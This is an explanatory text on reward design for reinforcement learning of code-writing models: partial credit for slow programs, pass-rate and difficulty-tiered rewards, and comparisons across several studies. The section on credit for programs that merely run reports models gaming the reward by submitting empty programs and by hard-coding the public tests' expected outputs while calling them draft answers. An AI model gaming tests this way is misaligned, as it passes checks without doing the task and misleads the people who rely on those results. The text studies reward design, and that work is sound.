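When evaluating the trained models, Gehring and colleagues ran each program on 20 tests, including private ones, and reported up to eight failures as feedback. The 70B model improved from 37.5% to 40.4% on the validation set and reached 41.2% on the test set, compared with 38.0% or 40.1% for public feedback alone. The 8B model improved from 17.2% to 18.1% on the validation set but fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on the test set. More tests therefore gave at best a small benefit, though they did not choose the tests for size or retrain the models with them. Nous Research lists feedback on time and memory violations from public tests among the extensions it would try next for NousCoder.

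## Partial credit for programs that time out

Partial credit changes the reward for a timeout, whereas a feedback message only gives the model information about it. A program that passes the small tests but times out on the large ones receives a reward between those for a failure and a full pass. Engineers usually introduce partial credit for hard problems, where a binary reward often produces no update. The risk is that the model learns to write brute-force programs because they receive most of the credit.

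A reward rule can give partial credit based on how many tests a program passes, or how many it passes before its first failure. It can also group the tests by difficulty or ignore a certain share of timeouts.

### Counting the tests passed

Under the pass-rate reward, a program that passes k of a problem's N tests earns

R = k / N

A variant squares the fraction, R = (k / N)², which takes more away from programs that are far from a full pass.

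Suppose a problem has 16 small tests and 4 large ones, and the model writes eight programs. One passes all 20 tests. Four use brute force, pass the 16 small tests and time out on the large ones. Three use an efficient algorithm with a small bug and pass 8 tests each. The table gives each program's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Reward rule | Full pass (1 program) | Brute force (4 programs) | Efficient with a bug (3 programs) |
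|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 (+2.65) | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (−0.38) |
| Pass rate | 1 (+1.46) | 0.8 (+0.56) | 0.4 (−1.24) |
| Squared pass rate | 1 (+1.70) | 0.64 (+0.46) | 0.16 (−1.19) |

The pass-rate reward encourages brute force, which the binary reward discourages. It also discourages the efficient but buggy programs much more strongly than the binary reward does, although their bug might take one line to fix. Under the pass-rate reward, the advantages of the four brute-force programs add up to 2.25, more than the 1.46 of the only program that solves the problem. Squaring the pass rate helps a little, but the exponent would have to be about seven to make the brute-force advantage negative.

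Without the full pass, the binary reward gives the other seven programs the same value, so there is no update. The pass rate still favours brute force, with an advantage of +0.87 for each brute-force program and −1.15 for each buggy one. The squared version gives the same advantages, because when a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. For the same reason, a small credit doesn't weaken the push towards brute force. If brute force earned 0.01 and the buggy programs 0, the advantages would still be about +0.87 and −1.15. A small credit has a small effect only in pipelines that leave out the division.

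The share of large tests also matters. If 14 of the 20 tests were large, a brute-force program would pass only 6 and score 0.3, less than the 0.4 that the buggy programs score.

Rewarding the pass rate is easiest to justify on problems the model cannot yet fully solve. A correct brute-force program shows that the model has understood the task, and rewarding it may lead to better programs later. This is plausible when the partial solution only needs improving, but less plausible for the closest-numbers problem, where nothing in the direct method's nested loop leads towards sorting.

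### Counting only up to the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained small models to revise their own contest programs. Their rewards depend on k*, the number of tests a program passes before its first failure:

Linear: R = k* / N

Squared: R = (k* / N)²

Partial credit is meant to let the model learn something from problems it can't yet solve, and the square is meant to shift the reward towards later tests.

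This rule works best against guessing. When half the answers are "no", the program that always prints "no" earns 0.5 under the pass-rate reward. Under the linear rule, with 20 tests in random order, it passes about one test before it reaches one whose answer is "yes", so it earns about 0.05. The judge can also stop at the first failure, as it can with a binary reward.

For slow programs, the reward depends on the order of the tests. If the small tests come first, brute force passes 16 of them before it times out, and again earns 0.8. A buggy program whose 8 passes are scattered may fail the third test and earn only 0.1, so the rule favours brute force even more than the pass rate does. If the large tests come first, brute force times out immediately and earns nothing. At best, the buggy programs then pass the first eight tests and earn 0.4, which gives them an advantage of +0.38 and brute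 force −0.83. Putting the large tests first adds little running time, since a brute-force program uses up the time limit once in either order.

Fu and colleagues treat the later tests as harder but give no rule for ordering them in their description of the training data. Most of the tests were small. The researchers chose problems with at least eight tests whose input and output were each no longer than 512 tokens, then kept all of these short tests and added up to eight others at random. A list of numbers that fits into 512 tokens has at most 512 entries, which the direct method handles in a few thousandths of a second in C++. The pressure to write efficient code therefore came from the few longer tests, under a limit of 8 seconds and 512 MB.

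### Grouping tests by difficulty

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, each problem has subtasks, and contestants earn points for each one they complete. Some subtasks have smaller input bounds, so a slower algorithm can earn part of the score. *MiMo* (2025), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, adapts this idea to training.

The team had several models attempt each problem many times and measured how often their programs passed each test. It then sorted the tests into difficulty levels, with the lowest pass rates marking the hardest tests. Let s_d be the score for level d, N_d the number of tests in it, and k_d the number of those tests that a program passes. The strict scheme gives

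R = sum over levels d of s_d × [the program passes every test in levels 1 to d]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The soft scheme divides each level's score equally among its tests:

R = sum over levels d of s_d × k_d / N_d

In the eight-program example, suppose the 16 small tests form an easy and a medium level of eight tests each, and the four large tests form the hard level. Li and colleagues note that key details of the *MiMo* reward aren't public, so assume scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three levels. Also suppose the buggy programs pass two easy tests, two medium tests and all four large ones.

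| Scheme | Brute force | Efficient with a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 (+0.38) | 0 (−1.13) |
| Soft | 0.5 (−0.69) | 0.625 (+0.10) |

The strict scheme suits problems whose levels build on each other, and it prevents a program from earning credit for lucky answers on scattered tests. But it still encourages brute force here, because a slow but correct program completes the lower levels. The soft scheme ranks the programs in the opposite order, because half the score depends on the large tests.

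That advantage disappears if the hardest tests are not the ones with large inputs. The grouping depends on how often programs pass each test, and a test with a small but unusual input can also have a low pass rate. If the models used to measure pass rates mostly write fast programs with small mistakes, the hard level will consist of edge cases, and a brute-force program may pass them all. To reward efficiency, engineers would have to group the tests by whether slow but correct programs time out on them.

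### Tolerating some timeouts

All the rules so far treat a timeout as a failed test, like a wrong answer. A different kind of rule gives no credit to any program with a wrong answer or a crash, and is lenient only about time. It can be a gate. If a program times out on T of N tests, it earns

R = 1 if T / N ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is the tolerated share. It can also grade the reward by the share of timeouts, for instance with R = 1 − T / N.

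A gate is most useful when the machines are unreliable. Suppose each run of a correct program has an independent 1% chance of a false timeout and the problem has 120 tests. If a program must pass every test, about 70% of correct programs fail. With a tolerance of 10%, a program can time out on up to 12 tests and still pass, so almost no correct programs fail.

The same tolerance can remove the efficiency check. If only 5 of a problem's 100 tests are large, a program that times out on all five gets full reward. The tolerated share of timeouts therefore has to be smaller than the share of tests on which slow programs time out. In the example with 20 tests, a tolerance of 10% allows two timeouts, so the brute-force programs fail and receive an advantage of −0.38, as they do under the binary reward. A tolerance of 20% allows four timeouts, so all four brute-force programs get full reward.

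Grading avoids this sharp boundary, but it gives brute force a reward of 0.8 and the buggy programs 0. The brute-force advantage is then +0.67, higher than under the pass rate, because the buggy programs now lower the average more.

### Li and colleagues' comparison

Li and colleagues made the most careful comparison of binary and pass-rate rewards. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested them on 403 newer ones. Every run lasted 768 updates and used the same settings apart from the reward. For one model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

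They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs solves a problem. Each table cell gives the average percentage over all test problems, first for the binary reward and then for the pass-rate reward.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 50.6 / 50.0 | 54.3 / 53.1 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 50.7 / 50.3 | 54.8 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
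| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 54.9 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 26.9 / 26.6 | 28.8 / 27.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

Models trained with the binary reward scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The two rewards gave nearly equal scores with a single attempt, except on Qwen3-4B, but with 16 attempts the binary reward led by about two points each time, possibly because the pass-rate reward made the models' programs less varied, which would leave less to gain from extra attempts.

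The differences are small. In the first row, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run missed and missed 8 that it solved. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that the pass rate brings no lasting benefit than that it does harm.

With GRPO, the first model improved faster early in training under the pass-rate reward, but the lead later disappeared. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit when full passes are rare, which fits the calculation above for a group with no full passes.

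They also tried two variants on the first model with GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, approximating the *MiMo* scheme, and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward afterwards. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as with the binary reward throughout, so starting with partial credit had no lasting benefit or harm.

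### Why more signal did not help

The pass rate did distinguish between programs much more finely. Among the groups that produced an update, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the programs in them earned a reward between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates.

They took an early version of the first model and 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. For each problem they obtained a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then applied one small update based on the group's pass rates and measured how much it changed the log-probability that the model would write the correct solution:

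Δ = log π_after(solution) − log π_before(solution)

where π is the probability the model gives to that text. The change was close to zero. Looking at programs one at a time, they found that within many groups some updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so that much of the effect cancelled out. When they added a reworded version of the correct solution to the group with a reward of 1, the change was clearly positive.

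This comparison favours the groups with the added solution, because the reworded text closely resembles the reference used in the measurement. The method would also miss progress towards a correct program that looks different from the reference. But the comparison supports the idea that a group of partial solutions provides little guidance towards a full one.

One of their examples is a slow program that must compute, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. Dividing the total product by the cell's value doesn't work after taking remainders, because 12345 is not prime, so some values have no inverse. An efficient program multiplies the product of everything before the cell by the product of everything after it, taking remainders as it goes.

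The brute-force program multiplied all the numbers into one integer and divided that by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before timing out. The method gives correct answers as long as no cell is zero, although Li and colleagues call the program fundamentally wrong. It is slow because the integer is so large. With 100,000 nine-digit cells, the product has about 900,000 digits, and the program has to divide it 100,000 times. Another program in the group took remainders along the way but had a logical error. It was closer to the efficient solution, but it passed fewer tests and received a lower advantage.

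To find out how common such cases are, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program for the 392 problems with the correct solution. A program counted as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and small changes could fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut that fits the tests, or was too inefficient. For 318 problems, the group contained both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than any helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

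When the analysis was repeated with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the 36.5% figure stayed fairly stable, varying between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share of problems with conflicting advantages fell as low as 21.5%, so it depends heavily on how the judge distinguishes helpful from harmful.

The labels also count a slow but correct program as harmful by definition, even if it would have helped the model find a faster one. Li and colleagues don't report how many harmful programs were merely slow. In the other 202 of the 318 problems, no harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one, so the pass rate often ranked programs sensibly. The study's time limit was always at least 10 seconds, and LiveCodeBench's tests are small, so many slow programs probably passed every test and were not included in this analysis.

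### Other comparisons and their results

Mistral's team tried the same replacement in *Magistral*, training a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 updates, once with the binary reward and once with a reward proportional to the tests passed. Training with the proportional reward discarded a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its responses lengthened more slowly during training. The team suggests that partial rewards may give a false signal to incorrect solutions and vary with minor differences between programs.

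The binary run had to generate more programs to fill its 250 batches. With the same amount of compute, the proportional run could have made more updates, so the comparison understates the proportional run's efficiency. It is unclear whether the extra updates would have closed the gap. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the early advantage of rewarding the pass rate disappeared with longer training.

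Fu and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 on about 8,700 examples, roughly half of them original problems and half requests to revise an earlier program. The next table shows the scores on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The last two columns show the scores when the model could revise each program up to 16 times using the public tests.

| Reward | Set 1, one attempt | Set 2, one attempt | Set 1, with revisions | Set 2, with revisions |
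|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Linear, up to first failure | 68.2% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Squared, up to first failure | 70.4% | 61.6% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

Both partial rewards beat the binary one by about four to six points, and the squared reward beat the linear one by about two. The sets have 167 and 175 problems, so a difference of two points is only three or four problems. The gap between the binary and partial rewards is larger and appears in all four columns.

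The binary reward did unusually badly here, barely improving on the untrained model with one attempt and ending slightly below it with revisions. This may be because many training examples asked the model to recheck a failed program without telling it what was wrong. Fu and colleagues say that the model rarely repaired these programs, so full passes were scarce. They also used groups of 8 programs, half the size of Li and colleagues' groups, which made it more likely that every program in a group would fail. Partial credit can help more when whole groups often fail.

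Counting only the tests passed before the first failure may also be a better rule than the pass rate because it gives less credit to programs that pass scattered tests. No experiment compares the two rules under the same conditions, so the conflicting results could come from differences in the rule, the data or the length of training.

Slow programs played only a small part in these results. Of the 2,721 failed programs that Fu and colleagues collected from the untrained model to build their revision requests, 280 (about 10%) had exceeded the time limit and 2,077 had given a wrong answer, so the improvement could come entirely from partial credit for programs that gave wrong answers.

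*MiMo* compares its strict and soft schemes with a reward that has no difficulty levels, but it shows the results only in a chart and gives no scores in the text. The team adopted a difficulty-based reward for its final model, which scored 57.8% on LiveCodeBench. That model also differed from others in its pretraining, data and sampling method, so its score is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

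### Credit for programs that merely run

Models can earn partial credit more easily by not attempting the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write in less common languages such as Julia, Lua and Fortran. They first tried giving partial credit to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output, and to programs that passed only the public tests. They then settled on a binary reward, which was 0 for any timeout or wrong output.

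In both cases the models were very likely to exploit the rule. Some wrote empty programs, which run without errors. Others copied the expected outputs of the public tests into their code and described the result as a draft answer.

An empty program also never times out, so if a rule rewards finishing cleanly and gives nothing for a timeout, an empty program earns more than a correct brute-force program that times out. The graded rewards described earlier avoid this exploit because they give no credit to a program with a wrong answer. Under the pass-rate reward, an empty program earns nothing unless some test expects empty output, but a program that contains copied answers can still earn credit for every test whose input it can match to one of them.

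### Grading timeouts separately

An experiment can show whether slow programs deserve credit only if it changes the reward for timeouts but not the reward for wrong answers. The comparisons of binary and pass-rate rewards change both. Chambon and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they tried many ways of combining correctness and speed in one reward. One rule was a gate that tolerated timeouts on up to 10% of the tests, and another graded the reward by the share of tests that timed out.

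In the runs that left out tests on which human solutions took more than two seconds on average, the gate did better than the graded reward on p50, the share of programs that are correct and rank in the fastest half of human solutions. The 7B model scored 29.2% with the gate and 24.8% with the graded reward, while CWM 32B scored 49.1% with the gate and 46.7% with the graded reward. Repeated runs can differ by about a point, so the 4.4-point gap on the 7B model is stronger evidence than the 2.4-point gap on CWM 32B.

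The example with eight programs suggests a reason. A graded reward gives brute force most of the credit and a positive advantage, while a gate at 10% gives it no credit if it times out on more than a tenth of the tests. Chambon and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these advantages but not their sign. Noise may also contribute, because every false timeout slightly lowers a graded reward, while occasional ones don't change a gated reward.

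The comparison is between two lenient rules, so it doesn't show whether either is better than failing a program at its first timeout. It also relies on the p-score, which a model can raise without changing its algorithm.

A direct experiment would compare training runs that differ only in the reward for timeouts, with no reward for wrong answers or crashes in any run. It would need test inputs large enough to make brute force time out, and problems on which the model's early programs are mostly correct but slow. It would also have to track which algorithms the model uses during training. If credit for slow programs helps, brute force should become more common at first and then give way to efficient solutions. If brute force stays common, the model has learned to collect partial credit instead of writing faster programs.

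## What models learn when large inputs are not checked

Partial credit reduces what a timeout costs. Leaving out the tests on which slow programs time out removes the cost altogether, and many pipelines do this unintentionally because their datasets contain only small inputs. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolative Weight Averaging Reveals Correctness-Efficiency Frontiers in Code RL*, trained a series of models to find out what they learn in that case. (The same study also appeared as *Correctness vs Efficiency*.)

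The idea came when the team compared two training datasets, CodeContests and CodeContestsPlus, while preparing a model to use tools. CodeContestsPlus has fewer tests but covers a much wider range of input sizes. Overall pass rates were similar, but training on CodeContestsPlus led to fewer timeouts and more wrong answers. In one comparison on hard problems, 28.9% of programs exceeded a time or memory limit after training on CodeContests, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContestsPlus. The datasets differ in more than test size, so the main experiment used only CodeContestsPlus and varied only which of its tests counted.

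### Six rewards from one set of tests

Each version of the reward ignores tests above a certain input length:

R_k(y) = 1 if program y passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

The threshold k takes the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A sixth reward, R_∞, requires a program to pass every test. All six rewards are binary, and a timeout on a test that counts is a failure in each.

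The closest-numbers problem shows where tests begin to check efficiency. As before, suppose that each number takes ten characters and that Python runs at one-sixteenth of 10^8 steps a second. For the table, suppose also that the problem has a two-second limit and a test close to each threshold.

| Reward | Longest list that counts | Time for the direct method | Reward for the direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
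| R_2 | 10 numbers | 0.00002 s | 1 |
| R_3 | 100 | 0.002 s | 1 |
| R_4 | 1,000 | 0.16 s | 1 |
| R_5 | 10,000 | 16 s | 0 |
| R_6 | 100,000 | 1,600 s | 0 |
| R_∞ | 200,000 | 6,400 s | 0 |

Sorting gets a reward of 1 in every row. The looser rewards also accept every program that a stricter one accepts, so the rewards differ only in how many slow or otherwise faulty programs they accept.

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate model with each reward, starting all models of the same size from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). The larger models started from CWM 32B before any reinforcement learning, and the smaller ones from the Qwen 2.5 7B base model, which the researchers first fine-tuned on public collections of worked solutions in coding and mathematics. They trained both sizes with a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, in groups of 16 programs.

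The 32B model trained separately in each of the rerun experiment's three settings, for 8,000 steps in pure reasoning, 8,000 in tool use and 4,000 in agentic coding. The 7B model trained only in pure reasoning, for 6,000 steps. In the tool-use setting, a model can run Python up to six times before it submits. In the agentic setting, it has up to 72 turns in its terminal.

The tool-use models began with some practice in checking speed. In an earlier round of training, a correct program earned full reward if the model had used a special tool for timing code on large inputs, and half if it had used only the ordinary tools. The researchers then fine-tuned the common starting model on successful examples from that round. In this setting, the results under loose rewards therefore show the effect of removing pressure to be efficient, rather than of never applying it.

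All the models were evaluated on the same LiveCodeBench problems, published between August 2024 and February 2025, using every available test. As in the reruns, a program's first failure on the size-ordered tests determined its label. Output that the software couldn't parse as a program had its own category.

### Slow failures give way to wrong answers

On hard problems, models trained with looser rewards exceeded the time or memory limit more often, and gave wrong answers less often, than models trained with stricter rewards. The share of problems solved hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern a correctness-efficiency frontier, because training with a different threshold trades one kind of failure for the other.

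In pure reasoning, all six models still had about the same mix of failures after 400 training steps. By step 3,600 their mixes had spread out in the order of their thresholds, and by step 6,400 the gaps were wider. All six runs used the same starting model and problems, so these can't explain the separation.

When the team compared the loosest and strictest models problem by problem, 43.7% of the loose model's resource-limit failures became correctness failures under the strict one. Some of this shift is chance, because the same model can fail differently on two attempts. Hidden bugs in slow programs explain some of it too, but the longer reruns and the language-model judge revealed them in only 15% to 20% of the pure-reasoning cases, depending on the reward. Most of the shift is probably due to real differences between the programs the two models write.

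The trade-off depends on how hard a problem is for the model. At 32B it appeared only on problems that LiveCodeBench labels hard, while at 7B it also appeared on medium ones. A model that can easily write the efficient algorithm doesn't have to give up correctness for speed.

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation (2025)* found a similar trade-off with a different kind of reward, one that measures speed directly. When test inputs separated fast algorithms from slow ones more clearly, models wrote faster programs, though possibly less correct ones. Models trained with GRPO improved the speed of their programs more quickly but became noticeably less correct later in training, while those trained with RLOO kept their accuracy better. The trade-off may therefore depend partly on the learning algorithm and not only on the tests.

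LiveCodeBench may also make the strict models look worse than they are. One published example is a problem about bars falling through a grid, with up to 200,000 rows, columns and bars. The loose model solved it in all five attempts and the strict model in none. Both first tried the same efficient method, a single pass over the bars in reverse order, which gave the wrong answer on the example in the problem statement. The loose model eventually switched to a simulation that moves the bars down one row at a time. The strict model used all six of its tool calls on variations of the single pass and submitted a program that still gave the wrong answer.

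The simulation is correct but slow. If 200,000 bars, each one cell wide, start side by side in the top row, it has to check 200,000 bars on each of 200,000 rows. That is 4 × 10^10 steps, which would take well over an hour in Python. Since the program passed, the benchmark's tests for this problem can't include such a case, and the success is a slow positive. Most of LiveCodeBench's tests are short, so the same thing may have happened on other problems. The loose and strict models have nearly equal solve rates now, but if the tests reached the stated input limits, the loose models would solve fewer problems and the strict models might do better than them.

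### Why a stricter reward need not give a better model

It seems that the strict reward should win. Its designers want programs that pass every test, and it pays only for those. A simplified mathematical model supports that expectation. Suppose training finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The probability of writing program y after training is then proportional to

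π_0(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where π_0(y) is its probability before training and β sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point. Zheng and colleagues use this formula to analyse partial credit, but it also shows what to expect from the six binary rewards.

Suppose 2% of a model's programs for the closest-numbers problem sort the numbers, 48% use the direct method, and 50% give wrong answers. Suppose also that β is set so that a full reward multiplies a program's weight by 100.

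| Reward | Sorting | Direct method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Loose (R_2) | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| Strict (R_∞) | 67% | 16% | 17% |

The strict reward gives a far better model, and in this idealised calculation it can never do worse than a loose one. If the loose reward accepts more solutions, the efficient programs share the same total probability with more programs. So something the formula leaves out must explain the flat solve rate.

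When every program in a group fails, the model gets no update. If 2% of programs use sorting, this happens to 72% of groups of 16 under the strict reward and to almost none under the loose one. Chambon and colleagues warn that a badly tuned time constraint can eliminate the learning signal completely. A model trained with the strict reward may therefore learn mostly from easier problems, for which it already writes some efficient programs that work.

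The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all problems and is evaluated on new ones. The model can learn a general habit, such as looking for an efficient method first. On a hard new problem, this habit makes it more likely to attempt a sophisticated algorithm but doesn't ensure that it gets the details right.

The habit of writing brute-force programs can change how a model fails without changing its solve rate. Suppose that on hard problems, 30% of the model's attempts at an efficient method pass and the other 70% give wrong answers. Its brute-force programs also pass 30% of the time, either because the problem allows a simple method or because the tests are small, but 45% exceed a resource limit and 25% give wrong answers.

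| Share of attempts using an efficient method | Solved | Resource-limit failures | Correctness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 13.5% | 56.5% |

Attempting efficient methods more often raises the solve rate only if those attempts succeed more often than brute-force ones. This fits the finding that the trade-off appears near the limit of a model's ability, where efficient attempts often fail. If efficient attempts succeeded 90% of the time and brute force 50%, moving from the first row to the second would raise the solve rate from 62% to 78%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often each trained model attempts an efficient method.

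Zheng and colleagues offer a compatible but less specific explanation. They suggest that reinforcement learning changes which kinds of solution the model favours, so the trained models may not form a strict order even when the rewards do.

### Averaging and extrapolating the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Because the loose and strict models started from the same weights, the researchers could combine them one number at a time:

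θ_α = θ_loose + α × (θ_strict − θ_loose)

Setting α = 0 gives the loose model, and α = 1 gives the strict one. Values in between interpolate, giving a weighted average of the two. Values outside that range extrapolate, continuing the change beyond either model. For example, a weight that is 0.50 in the loose model and 0.52 in the strict one becomes 0.51 at α = 0.5 and 0.53 at α = 1.5.

*Rewarded soups (2023)* had shown that interpolation can work between models trained with different rewards if they share a starting point. In the code experiments, interpolation reproduced the whole trade-off. As the interpolation weight α rose from 0 to 1, resource-limit failures steadily fell and correctness failures rose, while the solve rate stayed almost flat. This required two trained models instead of six, and each pure-reasoning run had used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours.

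When extrapolated beyond α = 1, the models exceeded resource limits even less often than the strict model and gave more wrong answers. Below α = 0, the opposite happened. The solve rate in the tool-use setting stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. At more extreme values, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before they produced a usable program, and the solve rate fell. The 7B model tolerated less extrapolation than the 32B model.

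Correct programs from a model extrapolated past the strict one also ran faster, at 1.14 times the speed of the strict model's overall and 1.30 times where the strict model's program had taken more than a second. These gains are modest compared with what a better algorithm can achieve. For example, sorting 200,000 numbers is more than 10,000 times as fast as comparing every pair. The average gain could come from a few programs that switched to a better algorithm or from small savings in many. But the larger gain on slow programs suggests that the direction in weight space is related to efficiency and not just to brevity or coding style.

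Other work extrapolates along a single training run. *Not All Steps are Informative (2026)* reports that weights and token probabilities change almost linearly during much of reinforcement learning, so predicting later stages from earlier ones can save compute. This kind of extrapolation continues everything the model was learning. Zheng and colleagues instead extrapolate between two finished runs that differ only in their tests, which isolates the effect of checking large inputs.

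The loose and strict models differ across nearly all 64 layers of the 32B network, but some layers affect the number of timeouts much more than others. When the team built hybrids by taking some layers from each model, the first and last 16 layers had little effect. Swapping only layers 24 to 31 produced about half of the full shift in timeouts. All the hybrids stayed on the same trade-off, solving between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems.

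The nearly constant solve rate also hides changes in which problems the models solve. Of the 123 hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every value of α, 28.5% at none and 47.2% at only some. Chance inflates the last figure, because a model may solve a difficult problem in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. Chance alone would not make the overlap shrink as the models grow further apart, though, and it did. Models with neighbouring values of α shared more than 80% of their solved problems, and those at opposite extremes about 55%. (The extreme models also solve fewer problems, which lowers the overlap somewhat.)

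Because of these differences, a pool of models can solve more problems than the best single model. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 problems in this analysis, a pool of interpolated models solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88. Pools benefit from having more attempts, so the researchers also compared them with the best single model using the same number of programs per problem. With 250 programs per problem, five models spread along the line beat the best single model by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.5), or about four problems. With only a few programs per problem, the pool could do worse than the best single model, because the extrapolated models add many wrong answers. Running the public tests first to discard faulty programs removed much of this disadvantage.

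The results fit better with strict and loose models that have similar ability but tend to use different methods. If the strict model were simply more capable, mixing the two would help little.

### Partial credit and feedback on failures

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a smoother reward could reduce both kinds of failure at once. Their first version gives one sixth of the reward for each threshold a program meets, which is the same as averaging the six binary rewards:

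R_shape = (R_2 + R_3 + R_4 + R_5 + R_6 + R_∞) / 6

The direct method for the closest-numbers problem meets the first three thresholds in the earlier example and earns 0.5. A second version depends on s, the length in characters of the shortest test input on which the program fails:

R = (log10(s) − 2) / 4  for s from 10^2 up to 10^6

A program that fails on a shorter input earns 0, and one that passes everything earns 1. In Python, the direct method reaches two seconds at about 3,500 numbers, or 35,000 characters. If a problem has a test of that length, the method earns about 0.64. (The published formula leaves out programs that first fail on an input of a million characters or more.)

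Models trained with either reward showed the same trade-off as before, and the continuous reward did slightly worse. Partial credit made the reward smoother during training but did not improve the final solve rate. This agrees with the experiments that found no lasting benefit from pass-rate rewards, although the partial credit here depended on input size.

The idealised formula suggests why. In the example with 2% sorting programs, a reward of 0.5 multiplies the weight of the direct method by 10, so the share of sorting programs rises to 27%, between the 4% for the loose reward and the 67% for the strict one. Averaging the two rewards produces a model between those that each would produce alone, but adds no information about how to fix a program. The researchers present this only as intuition, because their training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

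They then tried giving the model that information. In a method they call online fixing, each failed program leads to a new prompt containing the original problem, the failed code and a summary of the test results, but not the hidden tests. The prompt includes advice to look for logical errors after a wrong answer and for a better algorithm after a timeout. The model's repair counts as a separate training example, so a slow first draft gets no reward when a later repair succeeds. By contrast, in the training by Gehring and colleagues, a successful repair could also reinforce the draft before it.

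Online fixing generates extra programs for problems the model fails, and these might help even without the feedback. The control therefore generated the same number of extra programs from the original problem statement. The table gives percentages, and "Repair" is the share of failed programs that the model fixed in one attempt.

| Model and training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 5 attempts | All problems, 1 attempt | Repair, hard problems |
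|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B pure reasoning, standard | 29.2 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 14.1 |
| Extra attempts only | 30.8 | 48.4 | 61.2 | 14.2 |
| Online fixing | 30.9 | 45.8 | 62.6 | 17.9 |
| 32B tool use, standard | 34.6 | 52.0 | 64.5 | 15.5 |
| Extra attempts only | 34.7 | 54.8 | 64.3 | 13.4 |
| Online fixing | 36.2 | 52.9 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| 7B pure reasoning, standard | 13.7 | 27.4 | 45.7 | 7.4 |
| Extra attempts only | 14.3 | 29.2 | 45.6 | 7.9 |
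| Online fixing | 14.2 | 28.0 | 45.9 | 9.7 |

The clearest gain is in repairing programs, the skill that online fixing trains. When writing new programs for hard problems, the 32B reasoning model did about as well with feedback as with extra attempts alone (30.9% against 30.8%). With five attempts, feedback did worse than extra attempts in all three settings, possibly because feedback made the programs less varied.

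More encouragingly, online fixing reduced both resource-limit and correctness failures compared with standard training in 32B pure reasoning, while the other method reduced only resource-limit failures. Zheng and colleagues call this exploratory evidence that feedback can improve the trade-off itself. Online fixing's lead in solve rate narrowed later in training, so the method may mostly have helped the model learn faster.

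### What input length leaves out

The thresholds count characters, but a short input can still require an efficient algorithm. In another published example, the task is to find the largest n-digit palindrome divisible by k, where n can be 100,000 and k is a single digit. The input is two numbers, about eight characters in total, so even the loosest reward would count the problem's hardest test.

The loose model nevertheless searched downwards from a string of nines and timed out in all five attempts. For k = 5 and n = 100,000, the answer must begin and end with 5, so this search goes through about 4 × 10^49,999 candidates before reaching it. The strict model solved the problem once in five attempts, timed out three times and gave one wrong answer. This suggests that the loose model's tendency to use brute force extends to problems where an input-length filter would remove nothing. The evidence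 is weak, though, because it comes from a single problem with five attempts per model, and the strict model usually timed out too.

Long inputs can also be easy, as with random trees, so a higher threshold doesn't guarantee a harder test. Both kinds of mismatch make the rewards more similar. If the team had sorted tests by whether slow reference programs time out on them, the models might have differed more.

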